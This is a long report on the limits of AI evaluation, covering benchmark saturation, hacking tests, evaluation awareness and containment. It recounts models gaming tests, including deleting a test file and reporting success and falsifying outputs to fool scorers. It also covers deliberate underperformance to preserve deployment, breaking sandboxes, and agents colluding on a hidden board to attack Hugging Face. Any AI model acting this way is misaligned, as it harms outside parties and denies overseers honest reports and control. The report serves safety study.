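The ranking of benchmarks by saturation is more reliable than the count of saturated ones. The researchers calculated each benchmark's standard error as if it had only the square root of its real number of questions, so that a few very large benchmarks wouldn't dominate. Suppose the best model gets 90% on a 2,500-question test and the fifth best gets 88%. Treating the test as 50 questions gives a standard error of 6.3 points and a saturation index of 0.90, which counts as very high. Using all 2,500 questions gives a standard error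 of 0.9 points and an index of 0.006, which counts as very low. When the researchers recalculated the index with the real question counts, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, but their order changed little.

The index also doesn't measure quite what a laboratory needs to know. It would count a test as saturated if five models bunched together at 40%, even though the test still had plenty of room above them. In their strict usage, Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation rather than saturation, but they say the two are often difficult to tell apart.

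Their findings on what makes a benchmark last are mixed. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old, but the difference could be due to chance. Larger tests held up better, though this is partly a result of how the index is calculated, since more questions mean less noise. Keeping the questions private made no visible difference, but only four benchmarks were private, too few to be conclusive. Tests written by experts seemed more durable. The researchers named ARC-AGI as an example, but ten months later Faisal described ARC-AGI-2 as effectively saturated.

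Keeping test questions private can also prevent a model from being tested on them. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its private questions on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's rules required the company to retain the data. The same model refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam. A developer's precautions against misuse can therefore make a model harder to measure.

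### The cost in money and time

Suppose a tester wants 50 new tasks that would each take a skilled person 32 hours, and wants two people to complete each one to check how long it actually takes. That requires 50 × 32 × 2 = 3,200 hours of expert work. At a hypothetical $300 an hour, the bill would be $960,000, not counting the cost of designing the tasks or replacing people who quit partway through. Apollo estimated that running the finished test on a model accounts for perhaps 10% of the total effort and cost.

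Some tests avoid most of this expense. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten members of the public tried each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, and at least two of them solved it. They needed no training. But a test of virology or hacking needs people with rare skills, and as models improve, fewer people are qualified to write or check questions the models can't already answer.

Mistakes in a test matter more as scores rise. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a model that is always right will score about 95%, and testers may mistake the missing 5% for a weakness in the model. MMLU, an older benchmark of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions, had this problem by the end of 2024, when OpenAI's o1 scored 92.3%. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, told Time that mislabelled answers often make 100% unreachable on such large tests. Apollo gives the example of SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real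 software problems, many of which turned out to be too vague or impossible to solve. Software engineers had to check problems by hand to produce a corrected version. Akhtar and colleagues note that even that version contained tasks whose automatic checks rejected working solutions.

A million dollars is small compared with the hundreds of millions that Bengio and colleagues say it costs to develop a leading model. Time is a tighter constraint than money. Apollo estimated that a small team could need several months of full-time work to build one high-quality test suite, and models improve in the meantime.

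On METR's new suite, the best models' time horizon appears to double about every 3.6 months. Suppose the best horizon is 40 hours when work on a test begins, the test takes six months to build, and it needs to stay useful for a year after that. In those 18 months, the horizon would double five times, to 1,280 hours, so the test would need tasks that take a person 32 working weeks. One person couldn't finish even one such task in the six months allowed for building the test. Hiring more people would let the tester try out more tasks at once, but wouldn't shorten any of them.

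The result depends heavily on the rate of progress. AISI estimated in 2025 that the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. At that rate, the same test would need tasks of about 190 hours, or just under five working weeks, which is expensive but possible. Testers can also save time by estimating rather than measuring how long tasks take people, which is less accurate, or by skipping the human comparison.

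### How hacking tests changed

Tests of hacking ability have gone through the whole cycle quickly. According to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, earlier benchmarks covered isolated tasks. Some were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the tester plants a flaw in a program and hides text that the model can read only by exploiting the flaw. In others, the model had to find a previously fixed flaw in real software, chosen from cases missing from its training data.

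These tests measured whether a model could recognise and exploit a flaw when given the program that contained it. They left out much of what an attacker does, such as choosing a target and moving from one machine to the next. This hardly mattered when models could barely manage the isolated tasks, because a model that failed at one step would probably fail at a whole attack. In early 2024, models completed just over 10% of AISI's apprentice-level tasks, meant for someone with less than a year's experience. By late 2025, they completed half, and one model had become the first to complete a task that usually requires more than ten years' experience.

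David Slater, co-founder of Armadin, a company that sells automated attack testing, told Axios that his firm's agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. By the last quarter of 2025, Armadin considered those benchmarks "totally saturated". At about that time, models could still improve their scores on AISI's private tasks. The difference may be due partly to the tasks and partly to Armadin's effort, since it gave its agents extra training and help from human experts. Armadin has a commercial interest in the claim, but a well-funded attacker could take the same steps.

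The replacement tests cover longer parts of an attack. In late June 2026, Irregular, a testing laboratory that works with OpenAI and Anthropic, released a benchmark in which models try to run their own commands on someone else's machine, gain permissions they were not given and reach a restricted network. Wiz and Vals AI have been developing similar tests. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Google and Microsoft on a standard benchmark for jailbreaks that measures how much damage a jailbreak leads to, as well as whether one is possible.

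At least one newer test has already reached its limit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, another hacking test. The software developer Simon Willison notes that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 78.5%. On ExploitGym, Astra scored 42.4% and Sol scored 30.3%. ExploitGym is therefore still useful for comparing models, and will probably show whether the next one is better. Astra's score on it can't support a claim that the model is unable to exploit software, and OpenAI has not made that claim.

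Slater thinks even the current tests cover only the basics. He wants tests that resemble a company's working network and record how much effort or money an attack takes. Measuring cost would help show improvement even after a model succeeds at every test, because its attacks can still become cheaper and faster. It would also help in judging risk, since fewer people can afford an attack that costs $50,000 in computing power than one that costs $50.

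Realistic tests can be expensive. Using an unpublished software flaw is the best protection against a model having already seen the answer, but one flaw can cost between $50,000 and $100,000, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million, and testers would be bidding against governments that want the flaws for attacks. Each flaw also loses its value once the software's maker fixes it. One frontier company suggested that its model could search the open internet for new flaws, but such a test would be difficult to distinguish from an attack.

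### Other ways of judging a model

Uplift trials are the most direct way for a developer to assess misuse risk, because they measure what people achieve with a model's help. AISI's trial on virus protocols showed a large effect that no question set could have demonstrated. But organisers must recruit participants, let them work and judge the results, which can take months if the work happens in a laboratory. By then the developer may have a newer model. Trials also stop short of the actual harm, and volunteers may be less skilled or less determined than people who intend to cause it. If a trial finds no effect, the model may be useless for the task, or the participants may not have learned to use it well.

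Unsolved problems give mathematicians a natural supply of tests without a ceiling. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, so a fixed set of solved problems can measure little further progress there. Faisal mentions two results from 2026 that went beyond any such set: OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge working with Claude. A model can't solve an open problem by recalling a memorised answer, and a computer can check the proof.

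An unsolved problem is nearly useless as a rule-out test, though, because even a very capable model could fail to solve what no human has solved. Nobody knows beforehand how hard the problem is, either. Each problem also works only once, because later models may learn the solution in training. Testers can avoid this by giving several models the same new batch on the same day, which allows a fair comparison but provides no fixed scale for measuring progress over the years.

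Asking people is much quicker. Anthropic has surveyed its own researchers, who use its model every day on real problems, about whether it could do their work. But the survey measures their impressions, and they work for the company that wants to release the model. Expert forecasts can come from outsiders, who have less of a stake but also less information. Forecasters' recent record is not reassuring. Cotra, who follows the subject closely, wrote in early 2026 that she had underestimated AI capabilities again. Forecasters also use benchmark results to correct their expectations, so their forecasts are likely to get worse as the benchmarks run out.

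Data from real use shows how a model behaves without relying on a test to resemble real conditions. Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. This kind of evidence suits frequent, limited harms that a company can notice and correct. It is poorly suited to harms as severe as a biological weapon, because it arrives only after the harm has occurred. A company also sees only what happens on its own systems, and might never find out what a user did with an answer. It can gather some of this evidence before release by monitoring a model during internal deployment, but employees rarely behave like attackers.

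### Can AI build and grade the tests?

As models improve, they might take over some of the testing, and they already do much of the grading. AISI uses AI graders to score laboratory protocols from 1 to 10, where anything below 5 lacks an essential component, and has checked some of the protocols in a real laboratory. For Mythos Preview's attempts at Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers and checked the transcripts for signs that the model had found the answers online. In both cases, the grader had a scoring guide or a known answer to check against.

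Models do much worse at judging which work is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose between two proposals for AI safety research, across 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so even the best model was barely distinguishable from guessing. When Sarah Wang (2026) reran the test in November, two newer models scored close to chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Similarly, METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful.

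Models may suddenly become good at building tests, as they have at other things. For now, they can speed up the parts that have clear answers, such as writing code and checking for errors, but people still have to decide what a test should measure. If models took over that work too, it would create a new problem, because a laboratory would be relying on one model's judgment to show that another, perhaps closely related, model was safe.

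### Reasons for thinking that tests can keep up

Apollo believed that enough people, money and time could close the gap. A contributor to the online discussion of its essay, *Development and interpretation of evals is complicated*, argued that most of the open questions call for fairly simple experiments with quick results, which many people could run in parallel. The contributor compared the task to getting from the first transformer, the design behind modern language models, to GPT-3.5, which took a great deal of work, but mostly of the same kind. Even so, the contributor didn't think the field was on pace.

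Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that laboratories consistently report capability benchmarks but leave most safety benchmarks blank, according to *The perilous state of frontier AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. So besides a lack of money and people, part of the shortage comes from laboratories not running existing tests or not publishing the results.

Testers renew their benchmarks, but a new version may not stay hard for long. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) compares models on a harder subset of the physics test CritPt and on HLE-Diamond, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 on Artificial Analysis' robotics test while it was still a preview, and the company was already adding harder tasks. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4, which will require new ideas, in the first quarter of 2027. GPT-6 Astra nearly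 completed ARC-AGI-3 on the adapted set-up in September, so there will be at least three months without a version hard enough to challenge the best models. Laboratories have released several models since September.

Developers can also build a test quickly when the need is clear. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what it has permission to do. By September, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. Astra may well be better behaved, but a test that the newest model never fails can't detect further improvement, and this one covers a kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI already knew about.

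A stronger objection is that general benchmarks don't measure danger. A model that can solve ARC puzzles or answer exam questions can't necessarily help someone build a weapon. The fast turnover of famous benchmarks is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and the tests that laboratories use for thresholds have to be considered separately.

Besides its results on hacking, AISI found that models were up to 90% better than human experts at helping people troubleshoot laboratory experiments. On its tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers, success rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. These tests are simplified, and AISI had not seen any model try to copy itself unprompted. Still, an AI laboratory can no longer point to near-total failure on them.

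Some dangers also depend on things that a model can't provide. Even with excellent advice, a person making a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so a bottleneck assessment could stay informative for longer than a test of knowledge. AISI's troubleshooting result suggests that practical skill is becoming less of a barrier, while access to materials may be largely unaffected. Hacking has far fewer outside limits, since the whole attack can take place on computers. AI research is somewhere in between, because a model that could do all the thinking would still have to wait for experiments to run on a limited supply of chips.

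## Can a result be trusted if the model knows it is being tested?

Harder tests don't help if a model recognises them as tests and behaves differently as a result. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is probably in a test, and it seems to be growing. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned the possibility of a test significantly more often than earlier models. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, cites research on 15 downloadable models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. The research found that awareness rose with size as a power law, so each doubling in size multiplied it by about the same factor.

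### Which tests awareness damages

Tests of a model's tendencies are the least reliable when the model knows it is being tested. These tests are useful only for predicting how the model will act when nobody is testing it, and a model that behaves well only when tested would get the same score as one that always behaves well. The 3/n bound on undetected misbehaviour therefore doesn't hold for a model that behaves differently when tested.

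Capability tests are less vulnerable to this problem, because a model that genuinely passes has the ability whether or not it knew it was being tested. But a model that knows it is being tested might fail on purpose, for example to avoid restrictions the laboratory would impose if it passed. Researchers call this sandbagging, and it threatens the tests that laboratories still rely on to show that a model lacks a capability.

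Tests of classifiers should be largely unaffected, because classifiers work regardless of what the model suspects. Tests of the model's own refusals are harder to trust, because its refusals could depend on whether it suspects a test.

Researchers have checked whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour by editing its written reasoning. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research described two such experiments in a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. Covert behaviour, meaning actions that the model conceals, became more common when the researchers removed passages in which a model had reasoned that it was in a test, and less common when they inserted such passages into reasoning that had lacked them. Neither edit accounted for all of the behaviour. Hobbhahn suggested that deleting the visible text might leave some of the awareness in place.

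Awareness can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network, and left the model connected to the real internet, as it usually did at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

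Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the exercise as a simulation to find out why this had happened (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). As in the original incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Its supposed belief that nothing was real may therefore have been partly a rationalisation. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model seemed to think it was in a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects a test, because it could be behaving well for that reason.

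### Finding awareness that a model doesn't state

The simplest way to measure test awareness is to read a model's answers and visible reasoning and count the cases that mention a test. The count is a minimum, since a model can recognise a test without saying so. Visible reasoning is also becoming less reliable evidence, as Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found for AISI in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, and Wang and colleagues (November 2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) sets out five conditions that must all hold before people can monitor a model through its reasoning.

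The alternative is to look inside the model. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and researchers try to work out what they represent. Anthropic used two methods on Mythos Preview. The first was an activation verbaliser, which turns activations into short descriptions in ordinary language. Anthropic applied it to the activations just before each reply, where the model often stores information about what it will write, and checked the descriptions for references to a test.

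The second method was a probe. Anthropic wrote prompts that presented a situation as a test, and others that described the same situation without that framing. It then compared the average activations:

v = (average activations, framed as a test) − (average activations, not framed as a test)

The further a reply's activations lie along the resulting direction, v, the stronger the sign of awareness. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser. Anthropic had more confidence in the cases that both methods flagged.

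In one of those, testers had the model play a shopping assistant for a criminal marketplace, and a user asked it to buy highly enriched uranium. The model refused. In its written reasoning it discussed nuclear proliferation and never mentioned a test, but the verbaliser's output included the phrase "safety evaluation context". This shows unstated awareness, but not that the awareness caused the refusal, since the model might well have refused a real buyer too.

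In a more troubling case from training, Anthropic had told the model to make five failing software tests pass without modifying any test files. The model's fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. Its text never referred to grading, but the verbaliser detected reasoning about a grader across roughly 10% of the text. Another method of reading activations detected signs of rule-breaking but nothing about a grader. Anthropic did not test whether the hidden reasoning had influenced the model's actions.

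Anthropic measured how often replies showed awareness of being tested in its automated behavioural audits, in which one model puts another through staged scenarios. After excluding conversations in which the scenario itself mentioned testing, it found that 7.6% of replies showed awareness, mostly unstated, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In 465 coding sessions from internal use, only seven of about 2,700 replies (0.3%) showed any. However, coding sessions are mostly low-stakes, and Anthropic noted that false suspicions of testing might be more common in real situations as dramatic as the audits.

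The 7.6% also depends on counting single replies. About 29% of conversations contained unstated awareness, as did a majority of complete audits, each made up of several conversations. Part of that may come from "debrief" conversations late in an audit, which discuss testing more openly. Scenarios in which the model faced shutdown, or had a lot of autonomy when the stakes were high, were among those that triggered this awareness most often, and a laboratory would particularly want a natural response in them. Anthropic saw no obvious difference between the model's alignment scores on these scenarios and on the others.

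### Suppressing the signal

Similar scores don't prove that awareness has no effect, because the model might have behaved worse in those scenarios without it. Anthropic tested this by suppressing the internal signal. It built three directions in much the same way as the probe, representing recognition of a test, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. It then ran the audits again while subtracting a little of one direction at every layer of the model:

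h′ = h − 0.1v

Here h is the original activations and v is the direction, scaled to about the typical size of the model's activations. The model's output began to break down when the factor was much above 0.1. As a control, Anthropic also subtracted directions unrelated to safety, such as one representing the difference between a train arriving at a station and leaving it.

With the signal suppressed, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more. Its cooperation with people who wanted to misuse it increased most. Following harmful instructions from whoever had set it up and deceiving users increased less, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even then, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did with their awareness of being tested intact.

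Awareness had therefore made the audit results look somewhat better than they should have, but most of the good behaviour remained without it. The real effect could be larger or smaller than the experiment suggests. The subtraction was weak and may have left much of the awareness in place, in which case the real effect is larger. The directions may also represent more than awareness. If subtracting sensitivity to monitoring also makes a model less careful in general, the experiment overstates the effect. Anthropic also ran the experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview, with a slightly different set of scenarios.

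### Looking for deliberate failure

Anthropic looked for sandbagging in 1,000 transcripts from Mythos Preview's tests of dangerous capabilities. The set combined all 403 transcripts from the finished model's tests outside biology with a random sample of 597 from the helpful-only version's biology tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded every transcript for signs such as refusal and deliberate inaccuracy, and a researcher read the 20 it flagged. All 20 came from tasks related to AI research.

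Most of the cases had explanations other than sandbagging. In four, the model found a way to cheat, declined to use it and accepted a worse score. In five, it submitted a good answer and only then refused the task. The researcher classed one as possible sandbagging. The model had gained improper access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a less accurate result than it could have, because a near-perfect one might look suspicious. By its own account, it was trying to avoid looking like a cheat, which is different from trying to look less capable. Anthropic still found the behaviour concerning and had not seen it in similar tests of earlier Claude models.

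If the grader caught every case, finding one in 1,000 would put the true rate below about 0.5% with 95% confidence. But the grader was a less capable model that could judge only what Mythos Preview had written, so a deliberate failure would have looked like an honest one if nothing in the text revealed it.

Apollo found a clearer case in Muse Spark, a model from Meta. According to the overview *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Muse Spark stated that it was being tested at a higher rate than any other model Apollo had seen. It named both Apollo and METR in its reasoning, and it underperformed on purpose to preserve its deployment. Testers could identify this motive because the model had written it down.

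### Interpreting the results for Mythos 5.2

Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, showed very high awareness of testing and very good behaviour in separate tests. In an AISI test, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. In Anthropic's test, the model worked inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026).

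The fall from 39% to 3.1% looks like a great improvement, but awareness alone could produce one as large. Suppose that Mythos 5.2 would break the rules in 39% of scenarios, just like Mythos 5, except that it never does so when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in a share a of the scenarios, its score would be

(1 − a) × 39%

If a is 96%, that comes to 1.6%, which is lower than the score Anthropic measured. On these assumptions, the model would be no safer than Mythos 5 in any real situation it recognised as real.

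There are reasons to doubt this worst case. The 96% comes from AISI's test, and awareness may have been less common in Anthropic's. A model that considers it might be in a test also does not necessarily act on the idea. Anthropic's internal measure is stricter because it counts an audit transcript only if the activations connect awareness to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 43% on that measure, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. If *a* is 43%, the formula gives 22%, so awareness could explain only part of the fall. Opus 5.5 also did almost as well in the sandbox with less awareness, which suggests that training brought some real improvement.

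The two awareness figures therefore lead to very different conclusions about the same sandbox result. cheema complains that Anthropic's system card for the model gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changes the model's behaviour. Anthropic could get an estimate by repeating its suppression experiment on the sandbox test. It has acknowledged that the model's frequent suspicion that it is being tested makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) had already listed "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe" among its limitations.

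Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive of the models they examined after the July incident. But according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models could tell they were being tested.

### Making tests more like real use

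One response is to make tests that models can't distinguish from real use. The Longterm Wiki cites research by Igor Ivanov in which rewriting existing scenarios lowered the probability that a model would detect a test for scheming only slightly, from between 0.90 and 0.98 to between 0.80 and 0.90. In work under an AISI bounty programme, test environments fell into two groups, with detection probabilities of 0.7 to 0.9 for the unrealistic ones and 0.1 to 0.3 for the realistic ones. Realistic tests do seem possible, but small improvements to an artificial one may achieve very little.

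Realism doesn't guarantee that a model will take a situation seriously, either. In July, Mythos 5 reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but they were real. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

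Partly for this reason, Anthropic asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it suspects a test, since the consequences may be real, a property cheema calls evaluation invariance. If a laboratory could achieve it, awareness would no longer distort test results, and the laboratory wouldn't have to disguise its tests. But to confirm that a model behaves consistently, testers need to observe it at least sometimes when it doesn't suspect a test.

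Transcripts of earlier sessions can provide more natural test situations. Anthropic took transcripts in which a model had misbehaved, cut each one off just before the bad action, and had two versions of Mythos Preview continue from there: the finished model and a version from before the later training that turns it into an assistant. The finished model cheated on tasks and overstepped its instructions more often, but it deceived and took destructive actions modestly less often. Replays like these can therefore show which habits a stage of training has strengthened.

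These replays can't show how often such situations arise, because Anthropic chose transcripts that had already gone wrong. The earlier part of a transcript may also contain subtle misbehaviour that encourages more. Once the model departs from the original transcript, the tester has to invent what happens next, which may again look artificial. Replays can also only cover situations that someone has already recorded.

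### Comparing predictions with behaviour in use

Before releasing a model, a laboratory can also use its test results to predict how the model will behave, write the predictions down, and compare them with what the model does after release. This comparison doesn't depend on the model mistaking a test for real use.

Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows the value of evidence from outside a test's intended limits. In April, it judged the risk from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, to be very low. In September, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm as low rather than very low, because the incidents in its hacking tests had made it less certain. Staged tests alone had not prompted this small change.

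The evidence was slow to arrive, however. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents. The fourth, involving an early version of Opus 4.6, happened in January but was not discovered until August, because the first search had missed a set of transcripts with internet access. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other cases as serious. A laboratory can only use real behaviour to correct a prediction if it finds that behaviour, and at this scale it needs a model to do much of the searching.

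A judgment such as "very low" is also harder to check against later events than a numerical prediction. If the sandbox test's 3.1% held in real use, 200 comparable sessions should contain about six violations, and 20 would be strong evidence that the real rate was higher. The laboratory would need enough comparable sessions and a reliable way to spot violations. It would also have to keep monitoring after a good result, because a model that suspects it is being monitored might behave well only while the monitoring lasts.

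## Do testers have enough time, access and containment?

A good test is of little use if the tester gets the model too late or can't run it often enough. Testing can also do damage if the model escapes the environment meant to contain it, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026.

### Days instead of weeks

Some outside testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often share a single access point that accepts a limited number of requests, so they soon reach the limit. Thorough testing also costs more because larger tests use more computing power. Axios didn't say which laboratories were responsible. Outside reviewers' access has ranged from none before release to more than 20 working days.

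A cap on simultaneous requests can matter as much as the deadline. Suppose a tester has 50 long tasks, wants six attempts at each, and expects each attempt to take eight hours. If the cap allows 100 attempts at once, the tester can finish in a day. If it allows ten, the same work takes ten days, plus time to read suspicious transcripts and to repair and rerun broken tasks. A tester with only five days would have to halve the number of attempts, and would be more likely to miss an ability the model shows only occasionally.

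Uplift trials rarely fit into such a window because they can take months when they involve laboratory work. Anthropic ran them on an earlier snapshot of Mythos Preview, but outside testers can do this only if the developer shares a snapshot early. Testers who get a model just before release therefore have to rely mostly on quick automated tests, which are the tests that models are most likely to have saturated.

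Testers are in a weak position to ask for more time or access. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". He attributes the short testing windows and limited access to this.

A few weeks can be enough to find vulnerabilities when testers have good access. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it reported a similar result at OpenAI, where one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had also spent three weeks.

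### The Hugging Face incident

In early July 2026, OpenAI ran the hacking test ExploitGym with tens of thousands of agents based on several models. It intended most of the agents to work alone and without internet access. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that about 1,200 of the agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). By July 13, these agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face.

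According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and collected credentials. Some copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Agents also took over part of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud-computing platform. From July 13 to July 19, agents targeted OpenAI's own networks and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

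Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI, the company running the test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and the company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

Earlier signs had appeared in May, when agents began leaving each other messages during training. Late that month, an OpenAI team noticed both the messages and some forbidden internet access. On July 4, the agents' activity caused an outage in a shared internal service. Engineers rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board, and testing resumed. The people leading the response to the outage did not know what the board was or why it mattered.

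The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of the tasks are impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it, but they believed the scoring program would check how they got it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions, though it agrees that many agents kept attacking long after they had the right answer. OpenAI's version of the scoring program didn't check how agents got their answers, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

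No person had told any of the agents to attack Hugging Face. Some wrote that the attack was probably outside their instructions but joined anyway, while others refused.

The agents also falsified output in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, always on a small scale. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that these falsifications only rarely seemed intended to deceive people and were mostly meant to fool the scorer. But human testers depend on the same transcripts to find out what a model did, so a model that learns to falsify them to fool a scorer also makes them less reliable for testers.

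### Testing without the usual safeguards

OpenAI ran the agents with fewer safeguards than its products have because it wanted to measure what they could do. This is normal in capability testing, but it means laboratories test their most capable models with the fewest restraints. OpenAI later found that giving the models ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could make them more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym.

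Some protections don't interfere with the measurement. For example, a program can read an agent's reasoning and alert staff without making the agent less capable. OpenAI already had such monitors on many of its training runs and on most internal use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations. It estimates that the monitoring system it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI had improved its monitors with this incident in mind, so the estimate may partly reflect hindsight.

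OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It locked away the model mainly responsible and paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the pause and was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". On August 26, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

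OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The warning signs from May could matter to that claim, although they were probably harder to interpret then than they are now.

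Other testers have had similar failures, including AISI's July exercise with Claude Mythos 5 and the four incidents in Anthropic's hacking tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to independent investigation.

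### Deciding before the first test

A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was behind most of the attack, so a policy that required a safety decision only at release would not have covered that model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the incident, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. METR had warned in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment.

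Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo went further after the incident, writing, "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". That is too strong as a general rule, because release still matters a great deal for misuse. Most criminals can't get access to an unreleased model. But to guard against a model causing harm by itself, a laboratory has to make its first safety decision before it deploys the model internally, and even before it gives the model tools in training or in a test.

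This is circular, because the laboratory would normally use tests to find out how dangerous the model is. The laboratory can assume that the new model is somewhat more capable than the previous one and set up containment for that level of ability. It can then begin with a few closely monitored agents and increase their number and freedom only if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI's smaller runs after the pause follow roughly this approach.

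This kind of caution can make a test less informative. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents on the message board achieved things together that none could have achieved alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. A laboratory that tests agents only in isolation could underestimate what a large group can do. To measure that ability, it would have to deliberately let agents cooperate, under stronger containment.

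Containment may also get harder. Chan thinks that earlier testing, tighter isolation and better monitoring help, but that people will struggle to build a secure environment for a model much more intelligent than they are. OpenAI's environment had passed earlier checks before the July incident, so a laboratory can't assume that passing such checks makes an environment secure. But the incident doesn't show that containment is hopeless, because OpenAI had left out monitoring that it already used elsewhere.

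### Evaluators inside the laboratory
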